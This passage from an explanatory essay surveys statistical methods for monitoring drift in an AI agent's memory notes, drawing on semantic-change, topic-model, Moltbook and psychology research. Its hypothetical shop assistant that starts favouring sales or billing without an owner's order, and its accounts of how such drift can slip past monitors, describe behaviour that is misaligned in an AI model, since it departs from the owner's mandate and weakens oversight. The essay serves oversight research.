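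Matching also reduces the amount of text, which is already scarce. If 30 of a month's 100 paragraphs concern complaints, only those 30 can be compared. And matching can't measure drift in work that has no past counterpart, such as the first month of bicycle rentals.

### Null models and the laws of semantic change

A null model gives the values a statistic would take if nothing had changed. An example of why this matters comes from research on the history of language. Linguists often represent a word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. They measure change in its meaning by the cosine distance between its vectors from two periods, which is zero if the vectors point in the same direction. Researchers have used this measure to propose several laws of semantic change, including that common words change more slowly than rare ones.

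In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested these laws on English fiction from 1900 to 1999. They measured how much each word changed from decade to decade, then shuffled five-word snippets of text among the decades so that each contained an even mixture of the whole century. No word's meaning could change between these mixtures, but the law appeared anyway. The correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was −0.748 in the real decades and −0.747 in the shuffled ones.

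Rare words have noisier vectors. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that the expected distance between two random samples of the same text equals the sampling variance of the vectors, so it is above zero whenever the vectors have any noise. A monitor that measures the distance between March's and April's notes will therefore report some "drift" in every agent, and more of it when there are fewer notes.

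The choice of measure made a large difference. When Dubossarsky and colleagues drew repeated samples from a single year, 1999, the false correlation with frequency was −0.915 for raw counts and −0.295 for positive PMI. It strengthened again to −0.793 when they compressed the PMI table into shorter vectors, a common step in this kind of research. This favours plain PMI for an agent's notes, although their samples of ten million snippets were far larger than any agent's diary.

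Some evidence for the proposed laws remained. Frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real text and 56% in the shuffled text. The average word also changed more between real decades than between shuffled ones, so the method could detect genuine change once the researchers knew how much of the measured change was noise.

The shop owner can do the same with a permutation test on two months of notes. The program pools the notes, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, repeats the split a thousand times, and counts how often the groups differ by at least as much as the real months did.

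As with resampling, it matters whether the owner shuffles single paragraphs or whole days. Suppose 60 of 100 paragraphs are about service in March, and 45 of 100 in April. Shuffling single paragraphs produces a gap of 15 points or more about 5% of the time, which looks like evidence of a change. But suppose the assistant writes five paragraphs each working day, all on one subject, so service fills 12 of 20 days in March and 9 of 20 in April. Shuffling whole days then produces a gap that large about 53% of the time.

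A shuffle test can rule out chance as the explanation for a change in the agent's notes, but it can't rule out a spring sale, a new model or a new summary routine. Each of these can change the text, and with enough notes the test will detect those changes as readily as drift.

### Two studies of drift on Moltbook

Two studies measured change in what agents post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, studied individual agents. In February 2026 they took every agent with at least ten posts, split its posts into an earlier and a later half, and used a language model to turn each post into a vector. They defined an agent's drift as the cosine distance between the average vectors of the two halves.

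Most agents drifted modestly, without moving in a common direction or toward the average post on the site. Agents with more posts drifted less. Li and colleagues suggest that busy agents settle into a consistent persona, but also that agents with fewer posts may look more variable because their samples are small.

Sampling error alone could easily produce this pattern. Suppose an agent never changes, and any two of its posts have an average cosine similarity of 0.5. The expected distance between the two halves of its posts is about 0.17 with ten posts and about 0.02 with 100. Li and colleagues used randomised controls when testing whether agents responded to votes and to posts they had commented on, but they report none for drift. Shuffling each agent's posts between the two halves would show how much of the drift was noise.

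Of the two studies, this one has the more useful method for the owner of a single agent, who could apply it to notes as easily as to posts. Splitting the record in half dilutes a change that began near the end and can miss one that came and went, and shuffling would not fix this. Li and colleagues also had no information on what the agents' owners had asked for, so even a large distance might have reflected new instructions.

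*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook with two human forums by measuring how far the average word's vector moved from one period to the next. The figure for Moltbook was 0.2255 over eight weeks, about twice the 0.120 for Reddit over a similar window and the 0.111 for PTT, a Taiwanese forum with 19 years of monthly data.

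They also ran a shuffle test, in which the drift was 0.1007 for Moltbook and 0.0168 for PTT. They describe it as putting the periods in random order, but that alone couldn't produce the PTT figure. If two neighbouring months are far apart, any third month must be far from at least one of them, so the average distance between random PTT months must be at least about 0.028. The test's name, "token-shuffle", suggests that they shuffled the text itself, as Dubossarsky and colleagues did.

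If so, noise accounts for nearly half of Moltbook's apparent drift and about 15% of PTT's. Subtracting it leaves about 0.125 for Moltbook and 0.095 for PTT, so Moltbook's true drift may be closer to 1.3 times PTT's than to twice. This correction is rough, and there is no equivalent figure for Reddit.

Lin and colleagues put more weight on lag-one autocorrelation, here the correlation between how far a word moves in one period and how far it moves in the next. It was 0.622 for PTT, 0.313 for Reddit and 0.167 for Moltbook. Only Moltbook's was indistinguishable from the result of shuffling the weeks (p = 0.41). They take this as a sign that people build on a shared history of word use, while agents largely start afresh.

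The evidence for this is weak, because eight weeks of data yield only seven movements per word. When Lin and colleagues cut the longer human records into stretches of eight periods, the average fell to 0.039 for PTT and 0.021 for Reddit, both below Moltbook's 0.167. They treat the remaining difference from Reddit as support for their conclusion, but at equal length the difference is in the opposite direction. The owner of one agent with eight weeks of notes would have the same problem, with far less text.

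Lin and colleagues also compared individuals, and found that the average Moltbook agent's language varied 5.84 times as much over time as the average PTT user's. This result is hard to apply to monitoring a single agent, because the analysis included anyone with at least 50 words in each of four periods, and so little text produces a lot of noise. Raising the minimum to 150 words left the balance between individual differences and variation over time about the same, but they report no shuffled control for this comparison.

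Lin and colleagues caution against applying their results to agents with lasting external memory, which would exclude any agent with a memory store. But Moltbook's agents may have such memory too. Li and colleagues list the site as having memory for each agent, and Lin and colleagues linked 2,359 of 10,465 agents to OpenClaw, which keeps memory files. In any case, the main results pool posts from thousands of agents, so a word's use can shift because different agents are posting, even if no agent has changed.

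### A set of baselines for one agent

The owner of a single agent could reasonably use these five:

- a dated copy of every version of the mandate, along with a record of model and software changes
- at least a month of notes from after the agent settled in, which a person has checked against its actual work
- the previous four weeks
- past notes on the same kinds of incoming message, to consult when either of the previous two comparisons shows a change
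- shuffled whole days or weeks, to estimate the noise in each comparison

Someone with many similar agents should also compare each agent's memory files with those of the others. When the work changes permanently, it is safer to add a second fixed baseline than to replace the first, since the old one may be the only record from before a drift began.

The reason for using several is that different causes produce different combinations of results. The table shows where a difference should appear if there is enough text to detect it:

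| What happened | Checked early month | Previous four weeks | Siblings | Similar past messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent drifts slowly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| One agent drifts suddenly | Yes | For up to four weeks | Yes | Yes |
| Customers everywhere ask more about sales | Yes | Briefly, if sudden | No | No |
| One agent gets a new project | Yes | For up to four weeks | Yes | No |
| Every agent gets a new model that writes differently | Yes | For up to four weeks | No | Yes |
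| The owner tells one agent to put sales first | Yes | For up to four weeks | Yes | Yes |

Sudden drift and a new order from the owner give the same results in every column, and an observer can tell them apart only by checking the dated mandate. Word statistics therefore can't satisfy premise 4 by themselves. An observer could rule out several of the harmless causes by also checking an inbox, a log of model changes and a protected mandate, though a summary routine that malfunctions in one agent might still be mistaken for drift. Nobody has yet tried combining these checks on agents known to have drifted.

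## Topic models and shifts in attention

Tracking the shares of service and sales in an agent's notes works only if the owner knows in advance which subjects to count. An owner who counted just those two would miss an assistant that had started to spend its time redesigning the shop's website. A topic model finds the subjects itself by learning groups of words that tend to appear in the same notes. It then describes each note as a mixture of those groups. Each group's share of the notes is a rough measure of the agent's attention to that subject.

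### How latent Dirichlet allocation works

Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, introduced the best-known topic model, usually shortened to LDA. It assumes an artificial process for writing a note:

1. Choose a mixture of topics for the note, such as 70% topic 1 and 30% topic 2.
2. For each word, pick a topic at random according to that mixture.
3. Pick the word at random from that topic, which is a list of words with a probability for each.

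No agent writes like this, but a program can work backwards from the notes to the topics and mixtures most likely to have produced them. Suppose the shop assistant has written five short notes, and we keep only the informative words:

| Note | Words | Topic 1 | Topic 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | refund, parcel, late, refund | 90% | 10% |
| B | discount, email, helmet, discount | 10% | 90% |
| C | parcel, late, complaint | 88% | 12% |
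| D | email, discount, customer | 12% | 88% |
| E | refund, complaint, parcel, discount | 70% | 30% |

One common way to fit the model starts by giving every word a random topic, then goes through the words again and again, reconsidering one at a time. Suppose topic 1 now holds the words about refunds, parcels and complaints, topic 2 holds the rest, and the program has reached "discount" in note E. It multiplies two numbers for each topic. The first reflects how much the rest of the note uses the topic, and the second how often the topic produces "discount" elsewhere:

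Topic 1: (3 + 0.5) × (0 + 0.1) / (10 + 0.8) = 0.032

Topic 2: (0 + 0.5) × (3 + 0.1) / (7 + 0.8) = 0.199

The other three words in note E belong to topic 1, but "discount" accounts for none of topic 1's ten words and three of topic 2's seven. The small constants (0.5 for each topic and 0.1 for each of the eight different words) work like additive smoothing, so a zero count doesn't rule out a topic. The program puts "discount" in topic 2 with a probability of 0.199 / (0.032 + 0.199), or 86%. After many passes the assignments stabilize, and the shares in the table follow from the counts. Note E might describe a complaint that ended in a discount, so 70% and 30% is a sensible result.

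A person still has to read the words in topic 1 and decide to call it "service". Blei and colleagues use the word "topic" for convenience and claim only that these word lists are useful for describing text.

LDA ignores word order, which is a serious problem for tracking priorities because it treats "complaints before offers" and "offers before complaints" as the same note. It also ignores the order of the notes, so the owner can see a trend only by averaging the topic shares for each month afterwards. Someone also has to choose the number of topics beforehand.

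### Grouping notes by meaning

Newer methods begin with the meaning of a whole note instead of its word counts. Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, describes one that works in four steps:

1. A language model turns each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places notes with similar meanings close together. "Refund" and "money back" can end up near each other without sharing a word.
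2. A second program shortens the lists, because with hundreds of numbers the nearest and farthest notes come out at almost the same distance.
3. A third program looks for dense clusters of notes, and leaves out any note that fits none of them.
4. A formula picks the words that best describe each cluster.

The formula multiplies a word's count in the cluster by ln(1 + A/f), where A is the average number of words per cluster and f is the word's count across all clusters. Suppose A is 1,000. If "refund" appears 30 times, all in the service cluster, it scores 106. If "customer" appears 40 times in that cluster and 200 times overall, it scores 72. "Refund" therefore describes the cluster better, although "customer" appears in it more often.

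Grootendorst tested BERTopic and LDA on 44,253 of Donald Trump's tweets, the test data most similar to an agent's short notes. BERTopic's topics had an average coherence of 0.066, compared with about zero for LDA. Coherence here is the normalised pointwise mutual information between a topic's main words, which ranges from −1 to 1, so neither method did well. Grootendorst also cautions that coherence may not match human judgement for newer topic models.

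BERTopic's main drawback is that it gives each note a single topic, so Note E would count entirely as service or entirely as sales. Grootendorst suggests splitting documents into paragraphs or sentences, which would suit a daily log that covers several jobs.

### Measuring a shift in topic shares

Suppose the assistant's notes are 50% about service, 30% about stock and 20% about sales in March, and 30%, 30% and 40% in April. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence reduces the change to one number. With p for the old shares and q for the new ones, it is the sum of q × log2(q/p) over all topics:

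0.3 × log2(0.3/0.5) + 0.3 × log2(0.3/0.3) + 0.4 × log2(0.4/0.2) = −0.22 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.18 bits

Each unit corresponds to one yes-or-no question. Someone who guessed the topic of each April note using the questions that were most efficient for March would need about 0.18 more questions per note, on average, than with the most efficient questions for April.

KL divergence gives a slightly different value, 0.17 bits, if April comes first. It also becomes infinite if a topic with no share in March appears in April, as a new project would. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each month with the average of the two, here (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), and averaging the results. It gives 0.043 bits for this shift and can never exceed 1 bit.

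Like the distances between word vectors, both measures are above zero even when nothing has changed. If each note has one topic and the notes are independent, chance alone produces a KL divergence of roughly

(k − 1) / (2 ln 2) × (1/n1 + 1/n2)

where k is the number of topics and n1 and n2 are the numbers of notes. With 20 topics and 200 notes in each period, this is 0.14 bits. An unchanged agent would exceed 0.18 bits in about one comparison out of six. With three topics and the same number of notes, chance produces only 0.014 bits, and a result of 0.18 would be strong evidence of a change.

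Switching to Jensen-Shannon divergence doesn't help, because the chance level and the figure for the real shift both fall to about a quarter of their previous values. Using fewer topics does help, and so does collecting more notes. If each note is a paragraph, the shop assistant needs two months to write 200, so comparing single months would double the chance level to 0.27 bits. Runs of notes about the same job would raise it further. Shuffling whole days, as in the earlier comparisons, would give the owner a chance level for the actual notes.

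### Darwin's reading notebooks

The closest precedent for tracking one individual this way is *Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks* (Murdock, Allen and DeDeo, 2015). Charles Darwin kept dated notebooks of the books he read from 1837 to 1860, and the researchers found the full text of 665 of the 687 English non-fiction titles in them. They fitted an LDA model with 80 topics to these texts, which made up 647 catalogue records.

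"Exploration and Exploitation of Victorian Science in Darwin's Reading Notebooks" calculates two KL divergences for each book Darwin read and calls both of them surprise. The first compares the book's topics with those of the book he had just read, and the second compares them with the average of everything he had read before. For someone who alternates between philosophy and travel books, the first stays high, but the second drops once both subjects are familiar.

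As a null model, Murdock and colleagues kept Darwin's reading dates and randomly reassigned the same books to them 1,000 times, never placing a book before its publication. Darwin's surprise from one book to the next averaged 10.78 bits, against 11.41 for the random orders, so he tended to stay with a subject. His surprise relative to all his earlier reading averaged 2.96 bits, against 2.98 for the random orders, a tiny difference that is still unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02).

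A program then looked for the date on which each kind of surprise changed most clearly, without using any facts about Darwin's life. Surprise from book to book rose on 16 September 1854, a week after Darwin began sorting his notes for what became *The Origin of Species*. Surprise relative to all earlier reading rose on 27 May 1846, about four months before he began his long study of barnacles.

These matches are striking, but further checks by Murdock and colleagues weaken both dates. A standard test that penalises complicated models slightly favoured having no break in the book-to-book measure. For the other measure it favoured two breaks, one on 4 September 1854 and one between 1846 and 1854, with none in May 1846. The dates also moved with the number of topics:

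| Number of topics | Break in surprise from book to book | Break in surprise relative to all earlier reading |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 January 1845 | 27 December 1854 |
| 40 | 16 September 1854 | 4 September 1854 |
| 60 | 1 March 1845 | 4 September 1854 |
| 80 | 16 September 1854 | 27 May 1846 |

Late 1854 appears in every row, so Darwin's reading probably changed around then. But someone who fitted only the 20-topic model and looked only at jumps from book to book would have dated the change almost ten years too early.

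An agent's notes lack several things that made the Darwin study possible. The average catalogue record contained about 63,000 words even after the researchers removed common ones. An assistant that writes 300 words a day would take seven months to produce that much. Other people wrote the books, so Darwin's habits of phrasing could not affect the topics. He also chose what to read, whereas customers choose much of what the shop assistant writes about. His journal supplied independent dates to check the results against. A log of the files and web pages an agent opens would resemble Darwin's notebooks more closely than the agent's memory store does.

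Surprise also doesn't show which way the notes are shifting, which makes it awkward for detecting drift. Suppose half of the assistant's past notes are about service and half are about sales. A new note on either subject has a surprise of log2(1/0.5), or 1 bit. If the assistant suddenly wrote only about sales, the average surprise per note would stay at 1 bit at first. Comparing whole months would reveal the change at once, because the shares of service and sales would go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1), and the divergence between months would rise from about zero to 1 bit.

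### Telling a passing interruption from a lasting shift

In *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, Barron, Huang and colleagues (2017) fitted a 100-topic LDA model to 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament. They defined a speech's novelty as its average KL divergence from a set number of speeches before it, and its transience as its average divergence from the same number of speeches after it. A speech's resonance is its novelty minus its transience, so it is high when the speech differs from earlier speeches but resembles later ones.

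The same calculation works for weeks of notes. Suppose the assistant's topic shares move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) in the week of a spring sale, then return to their earlier values. That week has a novelty of 0.18 bits and a transience of 0.18 bits, so its resonance is zero. If the shares instead stay at the new values, transience is zero and resonance is 0.18 bits. Resonance therefore fits the requirement that drift be lasting. When nothing is changing, chance inflates novelty and transience by about the same amount, so subtracting transience from novelty removes most of that error on average.

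The owner can't calculate resonance until the later notes are written, so a four-week window delays the result by four weeks. A lasting instruction from the owner would also produce high resonance, just as drift would.

Resonance can also miss a decision that the agent records only once. From late 1790, the parliament's committees could settle matters with little discussion. Barron and colleagues found that proposals passed without debate had very high novelty but nearly average resonance, because the speakers had moved on to something else. The shop assistant might similarly write "offers before repairs from now on" in one note and never mention it again. That note could look like a passing interruption even if the assistant followed the rule for months.

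### Fitting topics to an agent's notes

Short notes are a problem for LDA because the smoothing constants can outweigh the words. With 20 topics and a constant of 0.5 for each, every note in effect gains ten imaginary words spread evenly over the topics. A note with ten informative words, all about refunds, would be rated only 53% about refunds, while a note with 100 such words would be rated 91%. If the assistant began to write shorter notes, its attention would seem to spread out. A smaller constant reduces this effect. Joining each day's notes into one document also helps, but leaves fewer documents to learn from.

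The results can also vary with the random seed, the number that sets the program's starting point. Murdock and colleagues report that their findings held up with different seeds, but they had 40 million words. A few hundred notes constrain the topics much less, so an owner could fit the model ten times and take a shift seriously only if it appears in most runs.

The number of topics affects the size of a shift as well as its date. Suppose refunds fall from 40% to 20% of the notes, repairs rise from 20% to 40%, and sales stay at 40%. A model that puts refunds and repairs in one service topic shows no change, while one that separates them gives a divergence of 0.2 bits. Dividing a topic into smaller ones can never lower the divergence, so an owner who keeps trying different numbers will probably find a shift. It is safer to choose the number before looking at the results.

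Refitting the model each month creates another problem because topic numbers are arbitrary. If service is topic 1 in March and topic 2 in April, shares of 60% and 40% will appear to have swapped, giving a divergence of 0.12 bits when nothing has changed. With 20 topics, the old and new ones may not match clearly.

One solution is to fit an LDA model once and keep it, since it can estimate the topic mixture of new notes. But a model fitted in March has no topic for bicycle rentals, so it would spread notes about them over the old topics. Grootendorst instead fits topics to the whole collection, then recalculates the words that describe each topic in each period. This gives new subjects their own topics, but adding May's notes and refitting can change the figures for April. The owner could use a fixed model to raise alarms and a refitted one to investigate them.

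The recalculated words can show changes that don't affect a topic's share. For example, Service might keep its 60% share while its typical words change from "urgent" and "today" to "later" and "queue". A monitor should leave off BERTopic's optional setting that averages each period's words with those of the period before, because it would show only half of a sudden change in the first month.

Templates can also produce topics. If every entry in the daily log has headings such as "decisions" and "things to remember", those words always occur together, and a topic model may well group them. A 20-word template makes up 20% of a 100-word note but 40% of a 50-word one, so this topic's share would rise whenever the agent wrote less. A new template, like the one that made Clavis connect every entry to identity, could cause a large shift overnight. Removing headings and copied reminders before fitting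 the model prevents most of this.

Even accurate topic shares would measure how much an agent writes about something, which may differ from how much those notes affect its behaviour. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports direct tests in which biased memories worsened agents' tool use. The researchers varied the biased share of the memories from 0% to 100% and found that even a small fraction could cause nearly the maximum effect. One line about favouring sales might therefore affect an agent more than forty about refunds, but it would barely change a topic model's results.

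### Comparing snapshots of the whole file

A coarser method skips topics, turns each saved version of a memory file into a single embedding, and measures the distance between versions. Lam and colleagues give a formula of this kind:

drift = 1 − cos(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current memory, K is a trusted reference, E turns text into an embedding, and cos is cosine similarity. Since the complete truth is never available, they suggest using a log of raw observations that nobody can alter as the reference. They also argue that if each rewrite adds at most a fixed error, correcting the memory against this log every N rewrites limits the accumulated error to about N times that amount. With nightly rewrites and weekly corrections, the file would never contain much more than a week's worth of errors. They did not test either idea experimentally.

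With that reference, the formula measures whether a summary still agrees with the log. If the shop assistant spends a month chasing sales and accurately logs and summarises what it did, the distance stays small. To detect changed priorities, an owner would have to use a checked early version of the file as the reference instead.

The distance can also make a big change look small. In the earlier example, the long-term file went from 40 service entries and 10 sales entries to 15 and 35. Suppose, for simplicity, that all service entries have one embedding and all sales entries another, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and that the file's embedding is their average. The distance between the two versions is then only 0.15, and it doesn't show which subject grew. Topic shares would show service falling from 80% to 30%.

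*TrajWiki* (Sun, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how these distances change over time. This memory system for conversational agents stores related updates as a chain of snapshots, with an average of 294 snapshots in 129 chains per dialogue. Neighbouring snapshots stayed similar even in the longer chains, while the first and last grew further apart. Sun and colleagues present this as a sign of healthy, gradual change, but the system adds a snapshot to a chain partly because it resembles what is already there, which helps keep neighbours similar.

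A monitor that compares each version only with the previous one therefore has the same weakness as a rolling window. If every update turns the embedding by 10 degrees, neighbouring versions have a cosine similarity of 0.985. After nine updates in the same direction, the similarity between the first and last versions is zero. Nine updates in random directions would leave it at about 0.87 on average, and 45 would reduce it to about 0.5. A growing distance from the first version can therefore come from ordinary turnover as well as from steady movement in one direction.

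Little evidence exists on where to set the alarm threshold. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 48 papers on detecting change in continuous flows of text. Only one dataset had labels showing when drift occurred, and these marked changes of sentiment during a soccer match.

### Assigned to billing or drawn to it

Suppose two copies of the shop assistant each devote 20% of their notes to billing in March and 60% in April. The first is following its owner's order to clear a backlog of unpaid invoices, while the second has come to put billing ahead of everything else without such an order. If billing is one topic and all other work is another, the KL divergence is 0.55 bits for both copies. Their resonance and embedding distances may also be the same. More notes would make it clearer that both copies had changed, but would not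 help tell the two cases apart.

Garcia and colleagues distinguish virtual drift, in which the inputs change, from real drift, in which the relationship between inputs and the correct output changes. A surge in billing questions would be virtual drift. But both of these assistants may be treating the same inbox differently from before, so matching their notes by incoming message would not distinguish them either.

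As with the stock clearance, an end date would help. If the first assistant clears the backlog by 30 April, its billing share should return to about 20% in May, while the second assistant's share has no reason to change. With 100 paragraphs a month, the gap between 20% and 60% is about six times its standard error, so topic shares could easily distinguish the two assistants. If the order has no end date, the owner has to rely on the dated mandate.

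A preference for billing might not change the topic shares. An assistant that did every billing job first but still finished its other work by evening would write about the same subjects in the same proportions as before. The order of entries in its daily log could reveal the preference, but LDA ignores that order.

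## Semantic networks and the evidence from psychology

An assistant can keep writing about the same subjects in the same proportions but start to connect them differently. Its notes might link complaints with repairs in March and with discount codes in April. One way to look for such a change is to draw the notes as a semantic network, a graph whose nodes are words and whose links show how strongly the words are associated. Psychologists build these networks from people's answers to simple word tasks. Some have tried to measure a single person's network, the closest human parallel to measuring one agent's.

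### How psychologists build the networks

In free association, a person sees a cue word and gives the first words that come to mind. The Small World of Words project collects these responses online in 20 languages. *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) describes the German collection, which contains 868,814 responses from 22,026 participants. Most participants saw 14 to 18 cues and gave up to three responses to each. For example, someone who saw "Kälte" (cold) might respond "Winter".

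The simplest way to turn these answers into a network is to link each cue to its responses. Another is to link two cues if people answer them with the same words. Suppose ten responses to "refund" are "customer" five times, "money" three times and "late" twice, and ten responses to "complaint" are "customer" four times, "late" four times and "angry" twice. The link between the two cues is the cosine similarity of the counts:

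(5 × 4 + 2 × 4) / (√38 × √36) = 0.76

Researchers often convert the counts to positive PMI first, so that common responses such as "money" count for less.

In relatedness judgments, people rate how closely two words are related, and the rating becomes the weight of the link. This needs no inference, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 190 for twenty words to 499,500 for a thousand.

In a verbal fluency task, people name as many members of a category, such as animals, as they can. In *Structural differences in the semantic networks of younger and older adults*, Wulff, Hills and Mata (2022) linked two animals if they came within two places of each other in someone's list. They then removed links that occurred only once or no more often than expected by chance. Of the three tasks, this one is the most similar to counting which words occur together in an agent's notes.

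### Strength, paths, clustering and modularity

Suppose the shop assistant's network has six words. "Complaint", "refund" and "repair" are all linked to one another at 0.8, and so are "discount", "offer" and "price". The only link between the two groups joins "refund" and "discount". The table shows what happens when that link grows from 0.2 to 0.8, as it might if the assistant began to offer discounts instead of refunds.

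| Measure | Meaning | Link of 0.2 | Link of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node strength of "refund" | Total weight of the word's links | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Average strength | Average node strength of all the words | 1.67 | 1.87 |
| Average shortest path length | Average distance between two words by the shortest route, where a link of weight w has length 1 − w | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Average clustering coefficient | How often two neighbours of a word are linked to each other | 0.78 | 0.78 |
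| Modularity | Share of link weight inside groups of words, minus the share expected by chance | 0.46 | 0.36 |

Three of the four whole-network measures change, but none shows which link caused the change. If the new link joined "repair" and "price" instead, all four would have the same values. They would also stay the same if the service words and sales words traded places throughout the network. An assistant could therefore swap its priorities without changing any of these measures. Node strengths and individual links show which words are involved, so they are more useful for detecting drift.

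### What group studies found

Much of this research compares younger and older adults. Wulff, Hills and Mata had 36 people in each group rate 2,253 pairs of animals. The older adults' networks had weaker connections, longer paths and less clustering. These differences were moderate to large when the researchers kept more than half of the links, but mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero when they kept only stronger links. Older adults' networks also resembled one another less, with an average overlap of 0.33, compared with 0.45 among younger adults.

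The fluency task gave similar results for connections and path length, but mixed results for clustering. *Reduced age differences in semantic memory networks* reports that age differences shrink when free associations cover more varied meanings. So the difference between two groups depends partly on the words and task the researchers choose.

Research on creativity has similar problems. *Local but not global graph theoretic measures of semantic networks* (Robinson, DeStefano and colleagues, 2023) reviews an influential 2014 study by Kenett and colleagues, which built one network of 96 words for highly creative people and another for less creative people. The less creative group's network had higher modularity and longer paths. But the differences were small, and pooling each group's answers made it impossible to tell whether those differences were typical of the people in each group.

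Benedek and colleagues (2017) built a separate network for each person from relatedness judgments. They tried three ways of turning ratings into links, and network structure was significantly related to creativity only when they kept every link above a fixed rating. Under that rule, someone who gives high ratings to everything will have more links, even if they see the same relations as everyone else. Similarly, a network built from an agent's memory files could look well connected because the agent writes long notes.

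A more recent study, *Introducing multiplex semantic networks as multifaceted representations of creative associative knowledge* (Haim, Haim and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from 518 people in four countries. The networks of more and less creative people differed in structure. The networks from different tasks also differed too much for one to replace the others.

### How stable one person's network is

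Group averages can be reliable even when measurements of individuals are not. In *Using Network Science to Understand the Aging Lexicon*, Wulff, De Deyne and colleagues (2022) gave eight people 3,000 cues each over several weeks to map individuals in detail. They repeated 600 of the cues, and each person gave up to 10,800 responses.

Only 53% of the responses to a repeated cue had also appeared the first time, so nearly half of a person's answers changed within weeks, though their knowledge of words probably had not. An agent that varied as much and gave three answers to each of 50 cues would change about 70 of its 150 answers the next time, even without drift.

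Each person's network did contain some information about that person. For instance, words they recalled in a memory test tended to be more central in it than words they missed. But a network pooled from all eight people predicted each person's performance at least as well as their own network did. One reason may be that pooling made it possible to distinguish strong links from weak ones. In the individual networks, only 2% to 6% of associations occurred more than once.

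Ratings are more consistent. In the study of animals, reliability across 300 repeated pairs was 0.74 for younger adults and 0.76 for older adults. These figures describe individual ratings, so they don't show whether measures of the whole network are equally reliable.

Robinson and colleagues tested this more directly. In each of four experiments, 70 people judged the same 20 words in two ways, by rating pairs and by arranging the words on a screen so that related ones were close together. The researchers then compared each person's two networks. As a null model, they paired one person's ratings with another person's arrangement. These are the correlations for networks that kept every link:

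| Experiment | Word centrality, same person | Word centrality, different people | Clustering, same person | Path length, same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 1b | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 2a | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 2b | 0.58 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Centrality measures how well a word is connected to other well-connected words. In every experiment, people's central words and the pattern of links between particular words carried over from one task to the other more than chance would predict. Clustering and path length mostly did not. Other ways of building the networks only sometimes gave higher correlations for these two measures.

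Even for centrality, much of the agreement came from associations that most people share, such as the one between a library and reading. In experiment 2a, the correlation was 0.46 between two different people's networks and only 0.58 between two networks from the same person. An agent's network would similarly contain many associations shared by any agent running on the same model, so a monitor has to look for changes in the other associations.

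### Recovering 250 known networks

Nobody knows a real person's true semantic network, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is measurement error. Aeschbach, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *Measuring individual semantic networks*, avoided this problem by simulating people whose networks they knew.

They started with 13,486 English words and a language model's estimates of how similar they were. They then made 250 different versions of this network by weakening some links, moving weight to others and removing links below 0.2. Each version represented one person. For free association, the chance that a simulated person gave a particular response was proportional to

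(link between cue and response)^10 × (frequency of the response)

The high power makes strong links dominate, so a response with a link strength of 0.6 is about six times as likely as an equally common one with a strength of 0.5. When judging relatedness, the simulated people gave the strength of the link plus random error.

The researchers tried 54 designs, with 10, 100 or 1,000 cues and 3, 30 or 300 responses per cue. The cues were narrow (all from one subject), broad (spread over the whole network) or mixed (several groups of related words). For free association, they converted the responses to positive PMI and linked cues by cosine similarity, then compared these networks with the true ones for the same cues.

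They asked two questions about each measure. One was whether its value was accurate, which they defined as within 30% of the truth on average. The other was whether it put the simulated people in roughly the right order, which they defined as a correlation of at least 0.5 between estimated and true values. The table gives the share of results that met each standard:

| Design | Value within 30% of the truth | Correlation of at least 0.5 |
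|---|---|---|
| 3 responses per cue | 13% | 25% |
| 30 responses per cue | 24% | 57% |
| 300 responses per cue | 49% | 68% |
| 10 cues | 36% | 44% |
| 100 cues | 28% | 55% |
| 1,000 cues | 21% | 52% |
| Narrow cues | 19% | 53% |
| Broad cues | 29% | 43% |
| Mixed cues | 36% | 55% |
| Free association | 20% | 38% |
| Relatedness judgments | 36% | 62% |
| All designs | 28% | 50% |

The values themselves were inaccurate, with errors ranging from an underestimate of nearly 100% to an overestimate of 7,730%. Only collecting more responses consistently improved accuracy, and even with 300 responses per cue, about half of the values were off by more than 30%.

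Comparisons between people measured in the same way were much better, but varied by measure:

| Measure | Value within 30% of the truth | Correlation of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength | 20% | 87% |
| Average shortest path length | 46% | 59% |
| Average clustering coefficient | 22% | 56% |
| Modularity | 24% | 43% |
| Node strength | Not tested | 37% |
| Weight of individual links | Not tested | 19% |

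Average strength had the least accurate values but the best correlations. Inaccurate estimates can still correlate well, just as a scale that always reads too low can still show who is heavier. For node strength and link weights, the correlation instead shows whether the estimates ranked the words or links correctly within one person's network, not whether they could follow a single link over time.

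Free association makes links look too weak when each cue has few responses, because two cues' response lists then seldom contain the same words, even when both come from the same source. Suppose two cues have the same 20 possible responses, all equally likely, so the true link is 1. With n responses to each cue, the average cosine similarity of the plain counts is roughly n/(n + 19), which is 0.14 with 3 responses, 0.6 with 30 and 0.94 with 300.

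The estimated strength of a link depends heavily on the amount of data. We can fairly compare two people who each give 30 responses per cue, but someone who gives 3 will appear to have weaker links than someone who gives 300, even if their true networks are identical.

The results also applied mainly to the words used as cues. When Aeschbach and colleagues compared the estimates with the full network of 13,486 words, the share of correlations that reached 0.5 fell to 33% overall, with 10% for ten cues and 50% for a thousand. For average strength, the share fell from 87% to 15%. An owner who tests an agent with words about refunds is therefore unlikely to learn how it connects other words.

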